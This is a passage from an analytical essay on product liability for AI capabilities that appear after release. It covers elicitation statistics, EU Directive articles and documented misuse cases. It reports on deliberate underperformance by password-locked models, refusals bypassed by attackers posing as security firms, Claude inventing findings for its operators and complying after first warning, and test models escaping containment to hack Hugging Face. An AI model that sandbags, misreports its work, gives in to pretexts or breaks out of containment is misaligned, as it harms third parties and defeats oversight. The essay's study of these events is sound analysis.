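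AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so two competent teams could easily get different scores from the same model. If no mistake has inflated either score, the higher one is the better estimate of what the model can do.

### What a clean result rules out

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task under those conditions, but if it fails, someone with a different set-up may still get it to do the task. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is a claim about one test configuration.

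Even for a single configuration, a test in which every attempt fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Suppose the producer in the invented case ran 50 simulated break-ins and all of them failed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The producer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 6%. At a rate of 5.8%, a customer who tried ten times would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

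As an approximation, n clean runs exclude rates above 3/n. Excluding a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long run, that would cost roughly $30,000, which a large producer could easily pay for one task in one scaffold. METR's protocol applies similar reasoning to its thresholds. If the 95% confidence interval around a model's score includes the threshold, testers must either run the tasks again, correcting for stopping as soon as the result looks good, or treat the model as above the threshold.

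The bound applies only to the scaffold and budget the testers used, however many runs they add. In AISI's study of long runs, models solved some tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A producer that stopped every run at 10 million might have recorded thousands of runs on those tasks without a success and reported a very low bound. That bound would have been correct for 10 million tokens but badly misleading for 50 million.

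The grader also limits what a test can find. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues mathematically that a test can't certify finer distinctions than its grader can perceive, and notes that a pass from a grader too crude for the task looks the same as a pass from a good one. The theory concerns whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. A model might also underperform on purpose, and according to Mahran, no test of behaviour alone could expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model.

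### Forecasting from a small test to mass use

A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send popular models billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave at a larger scale.

In their method, testers send a model the same prompt many times. The answers vary, and the share that are harmful is an estimate of the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In an invented example, Q(n) is one in a million (10^−6) for n = 100 and one in 10,000 (10^−4) for n = 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third when n grows tenfold. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion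 with each further tenfold increase, which gives a forecast of 10^−2.67 (about 1 in 460) for n = 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (about 1 in 60) for n = 100,000. This makes −log Q(n) a power law in n, which the researchers fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computing, in most of the experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of the probability of any useful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

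Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were weaker across all the test sizes tried. Of these, 72% came within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores. That difference would matter to a producer because underestimates make a release look safer than it is.

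In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers searched actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for a keyword specific to each substance. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when more than half of the answers to the worst prompt would contain the keyword.

Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most a thousandfold, though they expect the method to extend further. They drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their approach. This is the main weakness for finding latent capabilities. The method can estimate what a hundred times more of the same prompts would produce, but a customer who connects the model to a command line is sending it a new kind of input. Testers also have to decide beforehand which behaviour to count.

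### Recovering hidden abilities by fine-tuning

Testers rarely know what they have missed, which makes it hard to judge their methods. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding capabilities in models and then trying to recover them. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. The prompt can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate French words.

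The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of much weaker models. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the performance came back.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. A multiple-choice quiz required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's answers recovered less, no matter how many answers were used. Reinforcement learning with no worked examples, only a signal for right and wrong answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

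This is fairly encouraging for a producer whose experts can show the model what a good answer looks like, but they can't do that for an ability beyond their own. The artificial lock may also have been unusually easy to undo. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test tools or scaffolds, and they warn that these can give a system capabilities their experiments would not reveal.

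### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

OpenAI could not take back the parameters of gpt-oss-120b after releasing them, so it had a practical reason to run this kind of test first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They simulated a skilled attacker who had strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

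To test biology capabilities, researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, trained it to use a web browser, and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the release version would therefore have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

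Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally.

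Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require the solver to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Repeated attempts may help more. A fitted curve suggests that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on professional challenges to 75%. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system but may be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses.

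OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. That comparison helps in deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

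The researchers put much more effort into fine-tuning than into scaffolds. They gave the model a browser and a command line, but their main experiments did not use the more elaborate scaffolds that divide a task among several agents, although they cite evidence that these can help. They also had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

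Many of the failed hacking runs also had mundane causes, such as slow commands, misread tool output, and giving up too early. Some of these would count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines. The failures persisted after OpenAI's extra training, which suggests that such training could not easily fix them, but a better scaffold might still have prevented some.

### Whose efforts the producer should anticipate

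OpenAI's test estimated what a particular kind of attacker could achieve with gpt-oss, not the absolute limit of what the model could do. Goemans and colleagues think what an attacker could achieve is the more useful standard. They argue that a model's absolute limit becomes harder to find as scaffolds and computing time contribute more. Developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model within a given time.

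A producer can turn this question into a test plan with a budget, a level of skill and an end date, whereas a search for an absolute ceiling would never end, because the next scaffold might always do better. But the answer depends on which actor the producer chooses, and a producer in a hurry has a reason to choose a weak one. A single actor also represents a large customer base poorly. Thousands of customers try different things and publish what works, so the next customer starts with methods that no one person would have found. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* makes a similar point about open-weight models, whose developer probably can't build a test that represents the whole machine-learning research community.

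Testing before release also can't use methods that don't exist yet. The customer in the invented case could use any method that appeared during 2027, while the producer had only those available in January. Goemans and colleagues accept that even their preferred standard may not let a developer anticipate everything that others will elicit. They consider forecasting most promising for gains from computing time, harder for scaffolds, and harder still for assets the developer doesn't have. The other remedy is to keep testing after release, as new methods appear.

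The EU's AI Act now covers part of this work. It places special duties on producers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it identifies, measures and controls severe risks. Goemans and colleagues add that the Code requires monitoring after a model reaches the market.

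Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the criterion most relevant to latent capabilities. The grades measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may well test more thoroughly than its framework requires. Still, the grades suggest that an outsider could not tell from most of these frameworks how hard a company had committed to look for such risks.

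### Which later discoveries were within reach

METR's minimum scaffold of 2024 already included much of what the customer's program provided in the invented case, including a command line with visible output and a way to manage long tasks. A producer that checked only whether the model could break into computers without such a program had therefore left out a basic step. It would have had a fair chance of seeing the danger if it had run the model in a simple loop on a simulated home network. Fifty runs would have had a 99.5% chance of revealing the capability if one run in ten succeeded, but would probably have missed it if only one in a thousand did.

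If the producer pays for the testing, it can also find other things before release that users might discover later. It can test with token budgets as high as its customers are likely to afford. Before an open-weight release, it can remove the model's refusals and fine-tune the model to test for the dangers it has identified. It can also estimate how often a known kind of harmful answer will appear at scale, provided that users keep sending the same kinds of prompt.

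Combinations are harder to test, even when every part is already known. Ten yes-or-no choices about prompts, tools and memory give 1,024 set-ups. To rule out a one-in-a-thousand success rate in each of them, the producer would need about 3.1 million runs without a success. At $10 a run, that would cost about $31 million for a single task. METR designed its whole protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Testers therefore have to choose the set-ups that look most promising, and a customer may later succeed with one they skipped.

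No test in January 2027 could have included a scaffold based on an idea first published in June, or measured what the model would do with a government's secret list of software flaws. The producer might have left a wide safety margin for such things, but it would have had to guess the size. To try the June scaffold, it would have had to test the model again after the idea was published.

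## Cases in which capabilities came to light after release

Few documented cases resemble the invented one, in which a customer got a result from the model that its producer had never seen. When outsiders have made news with a released model, the producer or an earlier tester had usually seen something similar already. The later results differed in how much of the work the model did, how fast it did it, or whether the safeguards held.

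An alarming result after release can have several explanations. Users may have found a new capability by getting a result that nobody had got from the model before. They may have used a known capability at greater scale, with less labour or against more targets. Or someone may have got past a safeguard that the producer put in place to block harmful uses of a capability it knew about. Only the first explanation involves a latent capability in the strict sense. One incident can involve all three, and the injured person's loss is the same whichever applies.

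### GPT-4 with chemistry tools

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. One of them connected the model to scientific papers, a chemical database and a program for planning syntheses. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the model used these tools to find alternative compounds that were for sale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's published account of the model's risks, describes this test and warns that someone could repeat it with a dangerous starting compound.

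A month after GPT-4's release, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, which connected the model to 18 tools, including a link to a robotic laboratory at IBM. From short requests, ChemCrow planned and produced an insect repellent and three known catalysts. It also helped chemists choose a new light-absorbing compound, which absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, compared with a target of 369.

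Bran and colleagues wrote that "new capabilities emerge" from combining GPT-4 with tools, and their comparison supports this. Expert chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on complex tasks. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on its training data. But when the researchers had GPT-4 grade the answers, it favoured those produced without tools, typically because they were more fluent. A producer that relied on this grader would have missed most of what the tools added.

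The result can't have surprised OpenAI much, because Andrew White, one of ChemCrow's creators, had tested GPT-4 for the company before its release. He told the Financial Times (2023) that when he connected the model to papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it suggested a possible chemical weapon and found somewhere to make it. White was presumably the tester in the system card, which includes a prompt with the same cycle of thought, action and observation that ChemCrow uses.

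ChemCrow could have a robot make a compound, which was a new result but only a short step beyond the test OpenAI had already published, which ended with buying one. Bran and colleagues report no harm, and they programmed ChemCrow to stop if a request involved a known controlled chemical. OpenAI's main safeguard came earlier, when it trained the release version to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

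### Finding where a photograph was taken

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models that can reason about images. Within days, people were uploading photographs and asking o3 where they were taken, according to TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025). One user wrote that o3 had recognised a library in 20 seconds. Users didn't have to write a scaffold, because OpenAI had built the image reasoning into the product.

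Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, ran a more careful trial, which the software developer Willison (2025) summarised on his blog. Over five rounds, o3 narrowly beat Patterson on points, although its guess was better in only two. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into some of the image files, and o3 flagged them as inconsistent with the scenery.

ChatGPT could guess where photos were taken before the craze began. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* reports that TechCrunch tried the same kind of photos on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and found that o3 wasn't much better. The same article traces the craze to an example in OpenAI's launch announcement. If that is right, the producer itself showed the public the capability. The 2023 GPT-4 system card covered a related ability, inferring places from text such as phone numbers,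 and warned that GPT-4 might help identify people if combined with outside data, but it did not cover images. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not address location searches.

The ability was already known, but it suddenly had many more users, and the producer had apparently not discussed the risk in its latest report. The early coverage describes how someone could locate a stranger from a picture on social media, but it mentions no actual victim.

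OpenAI defended the feature in a statement that PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reprints. It listed identifying locations in emergencies among the uses of image reasoning, and a company that advertises a use can't easily claim later that the underlying capability was unknown. OpenAI also said that it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. Those safeguards deal more with who is in a photograph than with where it was taken.

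### Espionage through Claude Code

The case closest to the invented one involves Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

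Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

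Anthropic had expected much of this. In June 2025 it found attackers using Claude for intrusions that people still directed closely, and it published the finding that summer. In a shorter announcement with the same title as the full report, Anthropic added that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had predicted further growth, but the speed of the change at scale stood out to the company.

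Whether the campaign revealed a new capability depends on whether one judges the individual tools or the operation as a whole. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and Anthropic describes its custom software as "integration rather than novel capabilities". But Anthropic also believes this was the first documented cyberattack that an AI system carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Goemans and colleagues cite the group's scaffold as an example of what bad actors can build on a highly capable model. The campaign seems better described as an increase in scale than as a new capability, because the model had already helped with intrusions and the scaffold mainly removed people from the process. However, a large enough increase in scale can create a new danger, and this one came close to doing so.

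Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but the operators got round this training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Monitoring eventually caught them because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It later improved its automated detection of hacking and began developing systems to give earlier warning.

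Outsiders can't check how much of this Anthropic could have found before release, because the full report doesn't identify the version of Claude that the group used, so they can't compare the campaign with that version's test results. Older models' test results are a poor substitute. OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that GPT-4 was bad at building working attacks, but stronger models had replaced it by 2025. Much of the difference between GPT-4's results and the campaign therefore comes from further training by producers, and only part from what users added.

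### The theft of Mexican government data

About six weeks after Anthropic published its espionage report, someone began using Claude Code to attack Mexican public agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, disclosed the attacks in late February 2026. According to Gambit's fuller April report, summarised in Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026), the campaign ran from late December to mid-February and stole 195 million citizen records, or 150 gigabytes of data.

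The attacker added very little to the model. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), the attacker wrote Spanish prompts telling Claude to act as an elite hacker. Paganini (2026) reports in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* that Gambit counted more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and did part of the work by hand.

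The hacking of Mexican government networks is the clearest example of a failed safeguard among these cases. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security writer Schneier quotes the finding by Gambit's researchers that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks. Anthropic already knew by then that people could use Claude Code to break into government systems, and had described the tactics itself. After Gambit reported its findings, Anthropic investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

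Gambit also found that automation made the intrusions much faster, but no account of the case identifies anything Claude did that Anthropic had not already reported in November. The main difference between the cases is that an outside company made the Mexican thefts public, after they had gone on for weeks, while Anthropic says it detected the espionage campaign itself.

### An attack during OpenAI's own testing

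In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a closed environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find information about the test. Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark by hacking it* (2026) reports that the two companies independently noticed and stopped the activity, then investigated it together. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its latest models for use in defence.

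This case is only partly comparable because no customer had added anything, but it shows that a producer can expect a capability and still fail to contain it. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes for Epoch AI that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the institute to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. It is more troubling that the models attacked a real company when their task was to complete a test. Capability tests may not reveal a model's tendency to act this way.

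### Claude Mythos Preview, found before general release

Anthropic discovered the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview early enough to restrict who could use it. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and was better than earlier models at working out how to exploit them. *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), from the American public radio station KIOS, reports that Anthropic limited access to about 50 companies and organisations so that they could secure important software first. Anthropic had no plans to release this model to the public, though it intended to release related ones.

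The finding rests mainly on Anthropic's own claims. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's statement that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. Some outside support comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and apparently found 271 flaws with the model, according to Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem*.

Mythos shows that testing before general release can reveal a dangerous capability and lead a company to change its plans. It was a favourable case for testing, though, because hacking was already a standard concern.

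Restricting Mythos also did not affect models already on sale. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, told KIOS that in early 2026 AI tools became noticeably better at finding flaws, after companies had released new models in late 2025. People who received the bug reports noticed the change weeks or months after release.

Better scaffolds may have extended what those models could do. Techzine describes OpenHack, a free set of agents that works with many different models. Hadrian, the Dutch company that made it, sells security testing and says its method found hundreds of flaws in open-source applications within hours, without an exceptionally large model. Hadrian's own figures make it less likely that only the most powerful models pose this risk, but they don't show that an ordinary model in OpenHack equals Mythos, since the two searched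 different software.

### Whether anyone was truly surprised

In each of these cases, somebody had already seen or predicted the general type of harmful capability. Some details were new, such as ChemCrow's use of a robotic laboratory and the degree of automation in the espionage campaign.

Better examples of surprise come from harmless behaviour. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, recalls that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and that two researchers later found strange gaps in it. When asked to repeat one unusual term, it answered with the number 128. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have predicted that particular failure. Kojima and colleagues improved a model's performance by adding one sentence to the prompt. This may also have surprised the producer, since the model was already on sale.

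Calling the harmful cases foreseeable risks hindsight bias. System cards mention so many dangers that a later incident will often match one of them, and a general warning about hacking is not a prediction of a particular attack. The earlier evidence also varies in strength. OpenAI had a test very close to ChemCrow. Anthropic had a trend and a less automated predecessor to the espionage campaign, so it could predict the direction of change but not the speed. For o3, the strongest evidence is that an older model could already do much the same thing.

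### What the record leaves out

The record contains only cases that somebody noticed, attributed to an AI model, and chose to publish. Ten incidents could be published whether eleven occurred or a thousand. Unanticipated cases may be especially rare in the record because investigators look first for the kinds of misuse they already know.

Interested parties wrote many of the accounts. Anthropic is the main source on the espionage campaign, and its estimate of the model's share of the work depends on request records that outsiders don't have. Its report ends by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. Security companies such as Gambit and Hadrian have their own reasons to publicise alarming results. The accounts may still be accurate, and Anthropic's includes facts that embarrass it, but independent confirmation is scarce. If liability discourages disclosure,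 as Ramakrishnan expects, the record is even less complete.

Producers publish more than the famous cases. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware research, has an entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that links to a later Anthropic report on misuse, from September 2026, and lists 37 group labels with it. The labels don't show how many of those groups found something new and how many used known methods.

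The Mexican thefts were heavily reported, but accounts of them differ. Expert Insights attributes them to one hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a small group. Both count nine agencies, but Paganini counts ten and a financial institution. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, dates the end of the thefts to January instead of mid-February. Anyone who uses such databases as evidence would need to check the original investigation.

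In every case here in which outsiders used a released model, the model was hosted, so the producer could study the requests. A producer can't do that with a downloaded model, so the absence of a comparable open-weight case here is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A capability that surfaced in a downloaded model might come to light only when a victim's investigators worked out which model the attacker had used.

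## Whether the capability was in the product when it was released

Suppose the family's investigators show that the customer used the model released in January 2027. The producer will probably reply that the model it released could not break into a network, and that the danger arose a year later on the customer's computer. The family will answer that the parameters never changed. Both claims may be true, so the court has to decide what it means for a capability to be in a product.

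### Three possible answers

The family argues that the capability was in the parameters from the start. Once the parameters are fixed, so is how the model responds to every possible input, and a later prompt only selects a response that was already available. This argument is convincing when the capability appears because the model runs for longer. A customer who lets the model use 50 million tokens instead of 10 million has supplied time and money, but it is hard to say that they made anything.

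The argument that the capability was already in the product is less convincing for some tools. A model with a calculator gets long multiplications right because the calculator can multiply, and the model only has to call it at the right time. A command line, however, runs whatever the model writes, so the ability to write the right commands comes from the model. A fine-tuned copy has new parameters, so the family would have to show that the extra training uncovered an ability instead of teaching one. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden programming ability with one worked example, which isn't enough to teach a model to program. Training on thousands of examples of working attacks, though, might well teach a model something new.

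The family's answer is also too broad, because it would count capabilities that the prompt supplies. If a user pastes an attack program into the prompt and asks for a copy, the model will produce one, but nobody would say that it had this capability at release. A court would need a limit like the one Greenblatt and colleagues set, that the prompt must not supply the capability itself. It would find this limit hard to apply to a scaffold that contains pages of expert advice.

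The producer argues that the capability belongs only to the combination of model and scaffold. Hacker and Holweg's article on modified AI models, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, lends this argument some support by treating every output as the joint result of the developer's and the customiser's work. The argument is strongest when a tool supplies something the model lacks, such as access to a robotic laboratory. It is weak when the model is simply run for longer, because there is hardly a second component. For a fine-tuned copy, it amounts to a claim that the copy is a different product, which is sometimes right.

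Many ordinary products are dangerous only in combination with something else. An electric drill needs power to run, but its manufacturer can't escape liability for an injury by blaming the electricity supplier. A combination excuses a producer only if the producer had no reason to expect it.

A third answer is that the defect is a missing safeguard, so arguing about where the capability lies is misplaced. The ability to find weaknesses in a network is valuable to its defenders. On this view, the model is unsafe because it attacks a stranger's network and nothing stops it. For a longer run, the safeguard might be monitoring, which is how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign. For a command line, it might be a refusal to attack a system without its owner's permission.

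Fine-tuning is the difficult case for this answer. As Ramakrishnan notes, anyone with a model's parameters and modest technical skill can fine-tune its safeguards away. The only remaining safeguards would be to keep dangerous material out of the original training or not to publish the parameters.

The safeguard answer makes the timing easier to prove, since the January 2027 version either had a given safeguard or didn't. The capability still matters, though, because a model that can't attack networks needs no safeguard against attacking them.

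### Safety under Article 7

EU law is closest to the safeguard answer, because the 2024 Directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, not as the presence of a capability. Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine in particular, four of which bear directly on latent capabilities.

One factor under Article 7 is the reasonably foreseeable use of the product. People were connecting models to command lines long before January 2027, so that use was easy to foresee, but the customer's purpose may also matter. The recitals include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Another recital refers to uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That description fits a customer who asked for a security check of their own network and whose agent also entered the neighbours'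 networks. It does not fit a customer who deliberately used the agent to break into other people's networks, because that behaviour is unlawful even if it is predictable. However, the phrase comes from a passage about presumptions of defect, so a court might not apply it to the whole of Article 7.

Under the rule discussed in that passage, a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A model that breaks into a network when its user asked it to sort some files seems to malfunction just as obviously. But if the user told it to break in, the model has done what it was asked, and the family would have to prove the defect in another way.

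Courts must also consider whether the product can keep learning or acquire new features after release. A model with fixed parameters does not learn in the usual sense, but it can use a new tool that someone describes in the prompt, and a claimant could call that an ability to acquire features. The recitals add that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm this causes. This is the closest the Directive comes to a rule on latent capabilities, but a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't create a separate rule. The producer would also reply that its model developed nothing and that only the customer's program was new.

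Under the interconnection factor, courts consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. If a scaffold or tool was foreseeable, the court judges the model's safety with it attached. The producer's argument that the capability came from the combination, not the model alone, therefore helps only if nobody could reasonably have expected the addition.

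The last factor is the date as of which the court judges the product's safety. This is the date the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the date that control ended. A manufacturer that still hosts the model in January 2028 has not given up control, so the court can judge the model by the safety people were entitled to expect in 2028, after a year of published scaffolds. For a downloaded model, the date is probably January 2027, unless the manufacturer's ability to publish a new version counts as control.

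Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists or that the producer later supplied an update. If the producer releases a version in autumn 2027 that refuses to attack networks without permission, the family can't win just by pointing to it. They could still use it alongside other evidence, for example to show that such a refusal was practicable. Article 7(3) also doesn't cover new knowledge about an old product, such as a demonstration that the January model could break into networks all along.

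### The defence that the defect came later

Under Article 11(1)(c), a producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, or probably arose afterwards. The producer has to prove this.

The defence concerns the defect, so it does not depend on where the capability was located. If the defect is that the model did not refuse such requests, it already existed in January 2027, and the defence fails whatever the customer added. If the released model did refuse them and a customer trained the refusals out of a copy, the defence looks much stronger. The family could still argue that the refusals were defective from the start because they were so easy to remove.

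Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to something within the manufacturer's control, namely a related digital service, software (including updates), a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety, or a substantial modification. A hosted model is software within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer makes the model unsafe by raising the token limit in June 2027, or by adding a command line to its own service, it can't argue that the defect arose after release.

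Article 11(2) also rules out the defence if the producer didn't supply an update that the hosted model needed to stay safe once customers' scaffolds improved. The article refers simply to safety, so its wording is broader than the relevant recital, which is about products with security flaws that attackers exploit. The producer might rely on the recital to argue that the rule doesn't cover a model that attacked someone else.

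The producer of a downloaded model is in a more favourable position. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example when the owner ignores an available update. The Directive also does not require manufacturers to provide updates.

The customer's own program is normally outside the producer's control. The European Union states that a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it, so offering customers a way to connect their software does not by itself bring that software within the producer's control. Another firm's scaffold would be within the producer's control if the producer presented it as part of its own product. In the recitals' example, a television maker remains liable for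 a faulty video application that it presented as included, although buyers had to download it from a third party's website.

The release date therefore matters less for a hosted model, where the parties would argue mainly about whether the defect was in the model or in the customer's program. It matters most for open-weight models, which the producer can no longer change after release.

### Pacemakers and identical copies

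A ruling on heart implants may help claimants who complain of a danger that had not yet shown itself. Boston Scientific, a medical device company, found a potentially faulty component in some of its pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The component made failure 17 to 20 times more likely than normal, according to *what constitutes defective product*, a note on the case by the law firm Michelmores. In a dispute between the company and two German health insurers, Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an implant was defective if its group had a raised risk of failure but, in the wording published by EU Law Radar, "a defect has not been detected" in the particular device.

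The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2015, under the 1985 Directive, that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may classify them all as defective without proof of a fault in the one at issue. The Court's reason, which Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*, was that the lack of safety in such products comes from their "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay for replacing a device if this was necessary to restore the level of safety that people may expect, according to the Court's press release, *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial* (2015).

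The analogy has some force. Every downloaded copy of a model has the same parameters, so the copies are more alike than pacemakers from one factory. Under the ruling, a product can also be defective because of what it might do. A producer could not defend a model by showing that it had behaved well for a year, just as Boston Scientific could not defend an implant by showing that it still worked.

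Whether the ruling applies outside medicine is debatable. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) think it covers only life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of premature failure, though they note that national courts might extend it. Courthouse News reports that the Court applied a higher standard of safety because the patients were vulnerable. The 2024 Directive hasn't clearly widened the rule. Its recitals allow a court to find a product defective without establishing an actual defect if the product belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective", but they link this to especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining devices. A general-purpose model might raise similar safety expectations if a hospital relied on it, but probably not if a hobbyist did.

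The word "abnormal" is also difficult to apply because it requires a comparison. Suppose comparable models break into a test network in 1 of 1,000 runs and the January model does so in 20. The ratio is about the same as for the implants. But if every leading model succeeds in 20 runs, the January model's potential for damage is normal for its kind, even though the family has lost just as much.

The most serious objection is that the Court solved a different problem. The insurers couldn't show which implants had the fault. With a model, everyone accepts that the copies are the same, and the dispute is over whether a feature they share is a defect. *Boston Scientific* doesn't settle that dispute. It still supports using tests of another copy of the January version as evidence if the customer's own copy has disappeared, but it would not support testing the original in place of a copy that somebody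 had fine-tuned.
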